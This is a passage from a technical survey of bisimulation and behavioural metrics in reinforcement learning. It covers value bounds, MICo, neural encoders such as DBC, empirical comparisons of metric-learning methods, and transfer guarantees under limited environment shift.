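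The forecasting bound becomes uninformative even when ε is small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every value lies between 0 and 100. If ε = 0.5, the bound is 2 × 0.5/0.01 = 100, which any forecast in that range satisfies. Yet 0.5 is only the distance between two bays that give rewards of 0.500 and 0.505 at every step. If distances were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the same ε would be 0.005.

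Ferns and colleagues give a sharper bound that uses the average distance from a state to the members of its own cluster, including itself. If we merge the grey and worn grey junctions, with grey as the seed, ε is 0.9 and the simple bound is 18, although no value exceeds 10. The average distance is 0.45, so the sharper bound is 4.5. The true error is 0.45, because the merged junction has a value of 8.55 and the originals have values of 9 and 8.1.

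On their 25-cell grid, the sharper bound rose and fell much as the actual error did, but became looser as γ increased. This suggests that the metric can be a good guide to which states to merge even when its guarantee is weak.

Tao and colleagues halve the simple bound by giving each cluster in the abstract MDP the rewards and transitions of one representative state instead of averaging over the cluster. Each state is then compared only with its representative, which is at most ε away, so the bound becomes ε/(1 − γ). They tested it on randomly generated MDPs with 20 states, running 100 trials at each of nine discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9. The new bound was much closer to the actual error than the old one. But at γ = 0.99, the ε at which the bound becomes uninformative only rises from 0.5 to 1.

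### The cost of computing the metric

Each round of the iteration solves one transport problem for every action and every pair of states. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is about two million problems per round. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the computation takes roughly |S|⁵|A| operations per round in practice.

The calculation also needs the transition probabilities. If we estimate them from experience, the estimates of W₁ tend to be biased. Tao and colleagues give a number of samples that is enough to bring every distance within η of its true value with probability 1 − α. For each action in each state, they require

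K ≥ ln(2/α) γ²R̄²|S|² / [2η²(1 − γ)⁴].

The proof has a small gap because it applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single transition probability, but all of them must be accurate at once. Replacing ln(2/α) with ln(2|A||S|²/α) fixes this. For the five known states of the junction example, with η = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the corrected formula requires about 3.1 million samples of each action in each state.

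This is far too cautious. The only random move in the example is the right turn at the worn grey junction, and if we know that, about 600 trials of that turn are enough.

### Distances that depend on a policy

Castro reduces the work by considering only what the agent actually does. Let R^π(s) be the average reward in state s under policy π, and P^π(·|s) the distribution of the next state. The policy-dependent metric is the solution of

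d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ W₁(P^π(·|s), P^π(·|t); d^π).

The metric d^π takes no maximum over actions, so bad actions that the agent never takes no longer affect the distance. Castro proves that |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t). Under the optimal policy, the grey and dim-bay junctions are at distance 0, and the grey junction is at distance 1 from the bay, which equals the difference in their values.

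In exchange, the metric loses the guarantee about individual actions. The optimal policy turns right at the grey junction and left at the blue one, and reaches the bay from both. The distance between the junctions is therefore zero, but an agent that treats them as the same state cannot act well at both. The bound on V^π is still correct, but it applies only if the agent can tell the junctions apart well enough to follow π.

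The bisimulation metric can also be smaller than the policy-dependent metric, as Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*. If a policy turns right at one of two identical grey junctions and left at the other, the bisimulation distance between the junctions is 0, but the policy-dependent distance is 9. Their values under this policy also differ by 9, so the bisimulation metric does not bound differences in V^π for an arbitrary policy.

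The bound on differences in V^π also depends on c, the weight that the metric gives to next states. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) considers a c smaller than γ, so that the metric gives less weight to the future than the agent does. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound then needs an extra term of 2(γ − c)/[(1 − γ)(1 − c)]. For γ = 0.9 and c = 0.8, this term is 10, which is already the whole range of possible values.

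### MICo: replacing the cheapest plan

The policy-dependent metric still requires a transport problem for each pair of states. The MICo distance ("matching under independent couplings") removes it. Instead of finding the cheapest way to pair next states, it draws them independently:

U^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ E[U^π(s′, t′)], with s′ drawn from P^π(·|s) and t′ from P^π(·|t).

This equation has the same form as the equation for a policy's value. It describes an agent that moves through pairs of states and receives |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| as its reward. Standard methods for estimating values from experience can therefore estimate U^π, and they converge to it if rewards depend only on the state. The computation falls to about |S|⁴ operations per round. Castro and colleagues also prove that |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ U^π(s, t).

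MICo gives up the guarantee that states with identical behaviour are at distance zero. Under a policy that turns right, the optimal transport plan between the worn grey junction and itself moves no probability, so it gives a distance of zero. MICo instead uses two independent draws, and these end with one in the bay and the other in the pit with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The MICo distance from the worn grey junction to itself is therefore 0.9 × 0.18 × 10 = 1.62. Its distance to the grey junction is 0.9, so it is closer to the grey junction than to itself.

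A state that leads at random to one of two equally good bays has zero distance to itself, because the rewards never differ. Castro and colleagues are therefore slightly too strict when they write that a state has zero distance to itself exactly when its future under π is deterministic.

Ordinary distances between vectors are always zero from a point to itself, which matters when researchers train encoders on MICo. The distance that the encoder's vectors reproduce is a reduced version:

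U^π(s, t) − ½U^π(s, s) − ½U^π(t, t).

The reduced distance no longer bounds the difference in values. The grey and worn grey junctions have a reduced distance of 0.9 − 0 − 0.81 = 0.09, but their values differ by 0.9. The MICo paper also gives a counterexample, though in tests on random MDPs the reduced distance exceeded the difference in values on average. The 2023 paper by Castro and colleagues later proved a bound for the reduced distance, but with an additional term.

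### Comparing actions as well as states

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the policy-dependent distances average the rewards before comparing them. Suppose a policy chooses evenly between an action that pays 0 and one that pays 1. The average is 0.5, the same as in a state that always pays 0.5. Their alternative first defines a distance between state-action pairs,

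G((s, a), (t, b)) = |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + γ E[U(s′, t′)],

and then sets U(s, t) to the average of G when π chooses a in s and b in t independently. They prove that G bounds the difference between Q^π(s, a) and Q^π(t, b), and that U bounds the difference between V^π(s) and V^π(t).

In Zhang and colleagues' motivating example, two states have the same average reward, but the policy chooses between different actions in each. The policy-dependent metric gives a distance of zero between them, while the new metric gives 2/[(2 − γ)(4 − γ)], or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that their metric distinguishes states better.

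A positive distance does not show that two states differ, because by the same equations a state can be at a positive distance from itself. If two actions give rewards of 0 and 1 and lead to the same bay, and the policy selects each with probability 0.5, two independent choices differ in reward half of the time. The distance from the state to itself is then 0.5, even though its next state is not random.

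The next table compares the distances under the optimal policy. The last column is the distance from the worn grey junction to itself.

| Distance | Grey and worn grey | Grey and blue | Worn grey and itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation metric | 0.9 | 9 | 0 |
| Policy-dependent metric | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| MICo | 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Reduced MICo | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| State distance U of Zhang and colleagues | 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 |

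Among the distances between states, only the bisimulation metric separates the grey and blue junctions. The distance G between state-action pairs also separates them, since turning right at grey is at distance 0 from turning left at blue and 9 from turning right at blue. An agent could use G to decide which action to copy, but averaging G over the policy's choices discards that information.

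## Neural encoders trained on behavioural distances, and what experiments show

A behavioural metric requires exact rewards and transition probabilities, which nobody has for a robot that sees through a camera. Researchers instead train a neural encoder φ so that the distance between two representations approximates the behavioural distance between the situations they represent. If the match were exact, an agent could measure the behavioural distance between a new image and a familiar one, and the bounds of the previous section would apply. In practice the match is rough, and the largest study so far suggests that most of the benefit comes from other parts of the training.

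### Learning from pairs of experiences

The best-known method is Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. The agent repeats these steps as it learns:

1. It encodes the current image x as a vector φ(x), chooses an action, and stores the image, action, reward and next image in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
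2. It draws a batch of stored steps and gives each one a random partner from the same batch.
3. It updates its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions.
4. For each pair of steps, it works out a target distance and adjusts φ to bring the two representations closer to that distance.
5. It trains a transition model to predict the next representation from the present one and the action.

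For steps i and j, the encoder's loss, which training tries to reduce, is

[ ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ)‖₁ − ( |rᵢ − rⱼ| + γW₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) ) ]².

Here ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, and P̂ᵢ is the transition model's prediction of the next representation. The inner brackets contain the target, which training holds fixed while it adjusts φ. Each update is therefore a small, approximate version of one round of the iteration that defines the metric.

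W₂ is a variant of W₁ that averages squared distances and then takes the square root. DBC uses W₂ because its transition model predicts a Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. The W₂ distance between two such predictions is √(‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖σᵢ − σⱼ‖²), so the agent can compute it without solving a transport problem.

Suppose the agent turned right at a grey junction and at a blue one, received a reward of 0 both times, and φ currently places the two images at distance 2. If the model correctly predicts the bay and the pit, which are 10 apart, the target distance is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the update pushes the two representations apart.

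Zhang and colleagues also give a bound for an imperfect encoder. Let L be the largest difference between ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖₁ and the true distance, over all pairs of states s and t. If we merge states within ε of each other, then, in the units of the previous section,

|V*(s) − value of the cluster of s| ≤ (2ε + 2L)/(1 − γ).

This holds for the original bisimulation metric but not, as stated, for the policy-dependent metric that DBC is meant to learn. Under the optimal policy, the grey and blue junctions are at distance 0, so a perfect encoder merges them with ε = L = 0. The bound then implies that the merged junction has the correct value, but its value is 4.5 instead of 9.

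Another difficulty is that L is a maximum over every pair of states, including states the agent has never visited, while training reduces an average over pairs in the replay buffer. A low average does not rule out a large error for some pairs, even among familiar states. The value bound in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, a 2026 method paper, relies on the same kind of premise, namely that the learned distance approximates the bisimulation distance.

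### Early results

In the first experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, and replaced the plain background with moving coloured circles or natural video. A method that learns by reconstructing its images generally did best on plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the other methods on video backgrounds. An agent trained with coloured circles also coped with video it had never seen.

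In a simulated motorway task, the DBC agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and next representations. However, the DeepMDP agent had milder crashes.

Zhang and colleagues also froze an encoder trained on a walking task and trained new policies on top of it for standing and running. They expect this to work when the new reward depends on a subset of the same features. An encoder trained for walking would not help a robot pick up objects, because the encoder would have learned to ignore them. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) similarly concludes that such representations suit a known reward better than a task that may change.

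### Explosion and collapse

A year later, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong identified two ways this training can go wrong. One is explosion, where the representations keep moving apart. True distances cannot exceed the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, but nothing in DBC keeps the transition model's predictions within this limit. If the model predicts next representations that are 2% farther apart than the present ones, the target is 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, times the present distance, even with equal rewards. Training the encoder to match this target increases the distance, which makes the next target larger still.

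A remedy known as DBC-normed caps the length of every representation at half the largest possible distance, so that no two can be farther apart than that maximum.

In a collapse, φ maps every image to nearly the same point. If the agent has only ever received a reward of 0, this gives a loss of zero, whatever the environment is like. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove a more general relation for deterministic transitions:

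average distance = average difference in reward / (1 − γ).

In the long run, pairs of next states have the same distribution as pairs of present states, so the average distance D satisfies D = R + γD, where R is the average difference in reward. If the agent spends one step in a thousand in a state with reward 1 and the rest in states with reward 0, R is about 0.002. With γ = 0.99, the average distance is about 0.2, while the maximum possible is 100.

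Collapse can also perpetuate itself, since a policy that cannot distinguish states is unlikely to find the missing rewards. The convergence proof for DBC assumes a continuously improving policy, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong object that a collapsed encoder can prevent this improvement. To encourage exploration, they add a bonus reward for transitions the model predicts badly. They also train φ to retain enough information to recover the agent's action from two successive representations.

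They tested these changes on a pole-balancing task that gave a reward only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC did poorly, while plain SAC solved the task until they added random numbers to its input. The capped encoder with the exploration bonus solved the task with and without the random numbers. On a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, every method without the bonus scored near zero, and DBC was unstable even with it.

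### Later variants

Later methods still regress on a target but use different distances. The table describes the versions that Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) implemented for their comparison, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*. In every method, the encoder also learns from SAC's errors in predicting value. "Self-prediction" means predicting the next representation.

| Method | Distance between representations | How it compares next states | Additional losses |
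|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | Does not | None |
| DeepMDP | None | Does not | Reward prediction, self-prediction |
| DBC | Sum over coordinates | W₂ between forecasts | Reward prediction, self-prediction |
| DBC-normed | As DBC, with capped lengths | Differences between forecasts | Reward prediction, self-prediction |
| MICo | Lengths of the vectors and the angle between them | Next images from the buffer | None |
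| RAP | Lengths of the vectors and the angle between them | W₂ between forecasts | Reward prediction, self-prediction |
| SimSR | Cosine distance | Samples from the transition model | Self-prediction |

SimSR scales every representation to length 1 and defines the distance between two representations as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. This keeps the representations from exploding, but it also limits the learned distance to at most 2, while the distances it should match can reach 100 or more. Luo and colleagues point out that an exact match may therefore be impossible. The limit also means that the learned distance cannot serve as a bound on differences in value.

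RAP (for "reducing approximation gap") corrects a bias in DBC's reward term. The policy-dependent metric compares average rewards, but DBC compares individual ones. If a policy is equally likely to receive a reward of 0 or 1 in a state, two rewards sampled from that state differ by 0.5 on average. RAP squares the difference, averages it, subtracts the variance of each reward and takes the square root. In this example the result is √(0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0, which is correct because the average rewards are the same.

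The comparison of next states has the same bias, which RAP's correction does not remove. Suppose an exploring agent turns left and right equally often at the grey junction. Half the time, two visits lead to the same place and the target is 0. The other half, they lead to different places and the target is 9. The average target for two images of the same junction is therefore 4.5, the same as for a grey junction and a blue one. To approach that target, φ would have to separate the two images by irrelevant details such as the lighting. The bias shrinks as the policy becomes less random, but the buffer still holds the older, more random actions.

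### Other gaps between the exact and the trained metric

Luo and colleagues prove that the exact bisimulation metric assigns distance 0 to any two observations with the same task state, however different their noise. The result applies to environments made up of a task state, which alone determines the rewards, and noise, such as a background, which changes independently of the task state and the agent's actions. They also assume block structure, meaning that every observation reveals exactly one underlying state.

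None of the trained methods targets this metric, because its maximum over actions is too hard to compute. The policy-dependent metric has the property if the policy also ignores the noise. But it can separate states that the policy treats differently, as with the two identical grey junctions earlier. Even an optimal policy may use the background to choose between two equally good actions. MICo generally lacks the property even when the policy ignores the noise.

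Training adds further errors. The target should reflect the current policy, but the rewards in the replay buffer come from earlier policies. The transition model is also inaccurate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the value bound of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong multiplies the model's worst error by 19,800. An error of 0.005, on a scale where distances reach 100, therefore adds 99 to the bound, while the values lie between 0 and 100.

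Finally, the metric loss competes with the value-prediction and self-prediction losses, and a compromise between the three need not minimise any of them. This also makes the experiments hard to interpret, because an agent trained with a metric loss may do well for reasons unrelated to the metric.

### A test of 370 configurations

Luo and colleagues designed their study to separate these influences. They compared the seven methods in the table on 20 tasks where the agent receives measurements such as joint angles, and 14 where it receives images. With different kinds of noise, this gave 370 configurations. In the measurement tasks, they appended between 2 and 128 random numbers to the measurements, and in some tests mixed the two with a random linear transformation. In the image tasks, they replaced the background, which makes up between 92.6% and 99.7% of the image.

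Most earlier studies reported only the rewards. Luo and colleagues also measured how well each encoder ignores noise, by a score they call the denoising factor:

DF = (N − P)/(N + P).

P is the average distance between the representations of two observations with the same task state but different noise. N is the same average for two observations drawn independently from the agent's experience. If P = 1 and N = 3, DF = 0.5. An encoder that removes all noise and keeps the task states apart scores 1, and one that cannot separate task states from noise scores about 0.

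The denoising factor is a useful measure of invariance, but a high score does not show that φ has learned the metric. Multiplying all distances by 100 leaves the score unchanged. An encoder could also merge the grey and blue junctions, keep the bay and the pit apart, and score 1. The score also depends on the policy, because the policy determines which observations the agent collects.

The next table shows returns averaged over the 14 image tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The backgrounds in training and testing came from the same distribution.

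| Method | Plain background | Grey video | Colour video | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

With five runs per task, confidence intervals for a single task are often hundreds of points wide, so small differences mean little. But DBC clearly did worst, although it had done well in the original paper. Grey video, the setting in which most of these methods became known, is a weak test. SAC, which has no special protection against distraction, lost only 21 points when grey video replaced the plain background.

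RAP had the highest average in three of the four columns, but this is limited evidence for metric learning. Luo and colleagues used the settings from RAP's published code, and they note that one of these, a weight of one millionth on the angle between representations, almost disables the metric learning.

SimSR scored far higher than the other methods on the measurement tasks. With 32 noise dimensions at the highest noise level, it averaged 843 over the 20 tasks, compared with 506 for DeepMDP, 502 for SAC and 304 for DBC.

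### What the metric loss contributes

SimSR differs from the other methods in several ways, so Luo and colleagues looked for the cause of its lead. When they removed self-prediction from a simplified version of SimSR, performance fell sharply. They then added layer normalisation, which rescales the coordinates of each representation, to the other methods. On six of the noisy measurement tasks, this raised the average return of DeepMDP, which has no metric loss, from 364 to 790, close to the 776 of SimSR, the best method with a metric loss.

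The most direct evidence comes from the "isolated setting", in which a SAC agent acts and gathers the data while a separate encoder learns from the metric loss alone. The encoder does not influence the agent, so all the methods learn from similar experience. If a method needs a transition model, that model trains on the encoder's output without changing the encoder.

The isolated encoders learned to remove some of the noise, so the metric loss has some use, but an encoder trained only on self-prediction removed more. Layer normalisation improved the self-predicting encoder greatly and the others only modestly. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not improve the denoising factor.

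This is fairly strong evidence against the usual explanation of why these methods work. The theory concerns an encoder whose distances are correct, so this evidence does not refute it. The tests also cover only simulated robot control with SAC, and a better approximation of the distances might still help.

### Attempts at a closer fit

Several recent papers pursue that possibility. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, argue that a fixed formula for distance is too rigid, since it treats all directions in the representation space alike. But if a neural network may output any number for a pair of representations, it can learn to match the targets by itself and leave the encoder almost unchanged. Their compromise is

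δ(z, z′) = √[(z − z′)ᵀ G(z, z′) (z − z′)],

where a small network chooses the matrix G for each pair. G can stretch or shrink different directions, but the distance still depends on the gap z − z′ and is zero when the two representations coincide. They report substantially better final performance when they add this distance to several existing methods. They also remark that guarantees about the target metric carry over unchanged. That is true, but those guarantees concern the target and give no limit on how far the trained distance departs from it.

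Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose distance between state-action pairs appeared in the previous section, also learn the weight c on next states during training. They argue that the best balance between present rewards and later differences varies between tasks and stages of learning, and they report higher returns when they add both changes to MICo and SimSR. A variable c complicates a guarantee, though, because if it settles below γ, the bound on values needs the extra term described earlier.

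*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation loss to a model that plans in representation space, and *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses a bisimulation metric to guide exploration. *SAVGO* (2026) abandons the full metric, citing its brittleness in practice, and instead arranges state-action pairs by their values.

### New backgrounds, same task

Most of the tests by Luo and colleagues involve no distribution shift, since the noise comes from the same source in training and testing. They changed the source between training and testing in 56 configurations. For the video backgrounds, they divided a collection of driving videos into 817 clips for training and 90 for testing. Each video run used 1,000 frames from four or five training clips, then switched to backgrounds from the test clips. Other runs used a single still image in training and a different one in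 testing.

All seven methods struggled with new still images. An agent that has seen only one background has no evidence that backgrounds can vary, and the metric loss cannot supply any, since every pair it compares shares that background. With video, the encoder at least sees many backgrounds behind the same task. Reward dropped much more with colour video than with grey video, where even SAC lost little. SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive throughout.

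*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* describes another weakness. In a two-dimensional maze with five added noise dimensions, an encoder trained with a bisimulation loss ignored noise that was independent from one step to the next, but began to represent the noise when it was correlated over time. The paper attributes this to the transition model, which learns to predict whatever is predictable. A video background is correlated noise, because each frame resembles the one before.

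All these background tests change only the noise and keep the task's starting states, dynamics and rewards the same. This restricted shift is favourable because the correct action in each task state stays correct. An encoder that passes has learned to ignore certain backgrounds, but its score is little evidence of how well it would handle a robot with a heavier arm or a junction whose exits have changed places.

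None of these tests covers the red junction. Its true distance from the grey one could be 0 or 9, so any distance a trained encoder gives is wrong by at least 4.5 in one of the two cases. In that case L is at least 4.5, and with γ = 0.9 the bound for imperfect encoders is at least 90, although no value exceeds 10.

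## Guarantees for agents when the environment may change only in limited ways

The background tests by Luo and colleagues changed what the agent saw but not the effects of its actions. If we assume a restriction like this, we can prove bounds for environments the agent has never encountered. These bounds are guaranteed only when the assumption holds, so it matters whether a user can check it before deployment.

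### Block structure and irrelevant noise

In a block MDP, the agent receives an observation x, such as an image, whose distribution depends on a hidden state z. Block structure means that the supports of these distributions do not overlap for different states, so each observation reveals exactly one state. A camera at the junctions satisfies this condition if no image could come from two different junctions. The condition fails in thick fog, because grey and blue walls then look the same and no encoder of single images can distinguish them.

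*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) uses a stronger premise for a family of environments, requiring the same observation to reveal the same state in all of them. The red junction violates this premise if it is a repainted grey junction in one environment of the family and a repainted blue one in another. Block structure therefore excludes such a family, but we cannot use it to tell which of the two environments we are in.

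Luo and colleagues note that block MDPs are no narrower a class than ordinary MDPs, since a state may include the whole background. A real restriction comes from the exogenous block MDP, which *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) introduced. It splits z into a task state s and noise ξ, with

P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ).

The agent's actions do not affect the noise, and the noise does not affect the task state. In the version that Luo and colleagues use, the reward also depends only on s and a. The original examples of noise are ducks that move through the agent's view and clouds in a navigation task. For driving, *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark with visual distractions, treats vehicles and obstacles as part of the task state and scenery as noise.

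Separating out the noise also reduces the amount of data needed. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) explains that a plain block MDP's state must include any time-correlated noise, and that the amount of data needed typically grows polynomially with the number of states. For example, a looping video of 1,000 frames would turn five task states into 5,000.

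The exact bisimulation metric removes such noise completely. To see why, consider two images of the grey junction, one under a clear sky and one under cloud, and compute the metric in rounds from a starting distance of zero. Suppose that after some round, any two observations with the same task state are still at distance 0. Each action gives the same reward from both images and leads to the same distribution over next task states. We can therefore pair every next observation from one image with a next observation from the other that has the same task state. The observations in each pair are at distance 0, so the two images are still at distance 0 after the next round.

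This argument does not depend on what the noise looks like, so it also covers skies the agent has never seen. Luo and colleagues call the property "perfect denoising", though their definition also requires different task states to remain distinct. The metric meets that requirement only if no two task states are bisimilar, but merging bisimilar states does no harm.

A user can partly check whether a background is noise by repeating the same actions in front of different backgrounds and comparing the results. The user still has to assume that untested backgrounds are noise, and this assumption can be wrong. For example, a self-driving car can treat clouds as noise until they bring rain, which lengthens its braking distance.

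### A camera that has moved

Mahajan and Zhang study a shift in observations alone. A context θ, such as the camera angle, determines how each state looks, while rewards and transitions stay the same. The agent's encoder φ takes both the image and θ as input. During training, a simulator renders each stored state from a second angle. The encoder learns to give both views the same representation and to make the distances between representations of different states match their behavioural distances, within each angle and across angles.

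Their bound for merged observations assumes block structure across all contexts. Let δ be the largest difference between a distance in the representation and the true distance, over all pairs of states and all pairs of angles. If we merge observations within ε of each other, then, in the units used so far,

|V* − value of the cluster| ≤ 2(ε + δ)/(1 − γ).

This is the DBC bound with its worst-case error extended to every angle. Mahajan and Zhang point out that finer clusters cannot compensate for a large δ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a δ of 0.5 makes the bound 10, the whole range of values. The theorem also has the same flaw as the DBC bound, because its proof applies a result about the original bisimulation metric to the policy-dependent one.

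Another of their theorems concerns an agent that assumes one angle while the camera is at another. It needs no bisimulation, only Lipschitz premises. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most Ld. Turning the camera by d then changes the image by at most L_f·d, the representation by at most L_φL_f·d, and the action probabilities by at most

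D = L_π L_φ L_f d.

With J for the expected return at the assumed angle and J′ for the return at the real one, the published bound is

|J − J′| ≤ [E(A) + 2γA_max D/(1 − γ)]/(1 − γ).

A is the advantage of an action, which is how much more return it yields than the policy's average action in that state. E(A) is the average advantage of the actions that the agent takes on the shifted images, and A_max is the largest absolute value of this average in any state. The bound is false as printed, because for γ = 0 it reduces to |J − J′| ≤ J′ − J, which fails whenever the shift lowers the return. Replacing E(A) with its absolute value corrects the bound.

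The same premises give a cruder bound that is easier to read. The shift changes the agent's action with probability at most D per step, and a changed action reduces the return by at most R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward. The total loss over all steps is therefore at most D·R_max/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1 this is 100D, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.1.

This condition is demanding. Suppose an image is 100 pixels wide and spans 50 degrees. A turn of half a degree moves a sharp edge by one pixel, which can change that pixel from black to white. Measured by the most affected pixel, the image has then changed as much as it can. For any larger turn, the bound is informative only if the encoder and policy respond so weakly that no change of image could alter the action probabilities by 0.1, which would mean the agent hardly uses its camera.

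In the experiments, simulated robots moved among bouncing spheres. Mahajan and Zhang trained one set of agents on camera angles drawn evenly from within ±3π/16 (about 34 degrees) and tested them at ±π/4 (45 degrees) on a walking task. Their method did better at the unseen angles than DeepMDP and a method that reconstructs images, with all methods given equal access to the simulator. In a separate test, removing every comparison between angles reduced performance significantly. These results are good evidence that explicit comparison helps an encoder generalise about 11 degrees beyond its training range. The experiments do not test the theorems, because they do not measure δ or the Lipschitz constants.

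Before deployment, a user can restrict how far the camera turns and compute upper bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants. Sampled pairs of images can show that δ is large but not that it is small, and there are no samples at angles outside the training range.

### A simulator that is slightly wrong

Mahajan and Zhang also bound the error from training in an inexact simulator. Suppose its rewards are off by at most ε_R and its transition probabilities by at most ε_P in total variation, for every state and action. For any policy, the simulated and real returns then differ by at most

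ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_P R_max/(1 − γ)².

The real return of a policy that is optimal in the simulator is within twice this amount of the best achievable real return, because the simulated return may be too high for that policy and too low for the one that is best in reality.

If a simulator omits the wear at the grey junction, a right turn always reaches the bay in simulation but only 90% of the time in reality. Then ε_P = 0.1 and the bound is 9, while the actual difference is 0.9. The bound allows for the same error at every step, but the agent meets it only once. Total variation is a greater problem for robots. If a real arm stops a millimetre from where the simulated one does, ε_P is 1 and the bound is 90.

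A further theorem adds an error in the images, measured by ε_f, the largest distance between the representations of a simulated and a real image of the same state. The image error adds the terms of the camera bound, with L_π·ε_f in place of D, and these terms need the same correction.

A user can estimate ε_R, ε_P and ε_f from recordings of the real system. But each is a maximum, and the recordings cover only the states and actions that someone has tried.

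### The distance between two environments

The generalised bisimulation metric of Tao and colleagues replaces total variation with a distance that takes account of consequences. For a state s in a source MDP M₁ and a state t in a target MDP M₂ with the same actions,

d(s, t) = max over a of { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(t, a)| + γW₁(P₁(·|s, a), P₂(·|t, a); d) }.

This is the single-MDP formula with one state taken from each environment, and it likewise bounds the difference between the optimal values of s and t.

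Tao and colleagues also prove a triangle inequality across three MDPs, so the distance from M₁ to M₂ is at most the distance from M₁ to M₃ plus the distance from M₃ to M₂. The proof joins the optimal transport plan from M₁ to M₃ with the one from M₃ to M₂, which gives a valid, though perhaps not optimal, plan from M₁ to M₂. For example, if corresponding states in a simulator and a test track are at most 0.02 apart, and those in the track and the road are at most 0.03 apart, then those in the simulator and the road are at most 0.05 apart.

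To transfer a policy, we choose a source state f(t) for each target state t, and the agent does at t what the policy does at f(t). Let D now be the largest distance between t and f(t), and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the largest regrets in the source and the target. The theorem is

ρ₂ ≤ [2D + (1 + γ)ρ₁]/(1 − γ).

We can derive it by going from the best value in the target to the policy's value there in three steps.

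1. The best value at t exceeds the best value at f(t) by at most D.
2. The best value at f(t) exceeds the policy's value there by at most ρ₁.
3. The policy's value at f(t) exceeds its value at t by at most D + γρ₂. For each action, the immediate rewards and the best later values together differ by at most D. From the next step on, the policy falls short of the best target value by at most ρ₂, which counts γ times as much.

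Adding these up gives ρ₂ ≤ 2D + ρ₁ + γρ₂, or ρ₂ ≤ (2D + ρ₁)/(1 − γ). This bound is slightly tighter than the published one, whose proof also allows for an error of γρ₁ in the third step.

If the reward at the bay is 1 per step in the source and 1.001 in the target, D is 0.01, so a policy that is optimal in the source loses at most 2 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.2 in the target. This guarantee is useful because the value is about 10. If the only change is that a grey junction becomes a worn one, D is 0.9 and the bound is 18, although the regret is zero.

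*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, December 2025) extends the metric to MDPs with different actions. The extended metric first measures distances between state-action pairs, then matches each action in one state with the closest action in the other and takes the largest of these matched distances. The printed formula reverses a minimum and a maximum in one of its two halves, so it would put the grey junction at distance 9 from itself. Under the intended definition, the grey and blue junctions are at distance 0, as in lax bisimulation.

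Transfer then also needs a rule for translating actions. The simplest form of the new bound assumes that this rule always picks the closest action. According to a footnote, leaving actions unchanged typically does this when both MDPs have the same actions. The blue junction is an exception, because an agent that copies the grey junction's right turn without translating it ends up in the pit, even though the distance is 0. The general theorem includes a term for badly matched actions and gives a bound of 90 in this case.

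Every version of the distance depends on the target's rewards and transition probabilities, so nobody can compute it for an unknown environment. The December paper's algorithm instead estimates it from data recorded in the target, using only the states with enough samples. The theorem, however, takes a maximum over all target states. A red junction that never appears in the recordings does not affect the estimate, but its distance could still be 9.

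The metric has more practical value for choosing between simulators. Tao and colleagues recorded data from a wireless network that served a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone, and built hundreds of simulators from the data. They trained an agent in each simulator and ran its policy on the real network. The largest regret rose roughly in proportion to the estimated distance, and a simpler measure based on total variation predicted it less well. A user could therefore rank simulators by estimated distance before training any agents. The ranking depends on the network continuing to behave as it did during the recording.

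### Finding the variables that matter

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues need no target data because they train in several environments and keep only what stays the same across them. They assume that the observation is a list of variables, some of which make up the task state, and that each training environment results from intervening on one variable, either by setting it to a chosen value or by changing how it varies.

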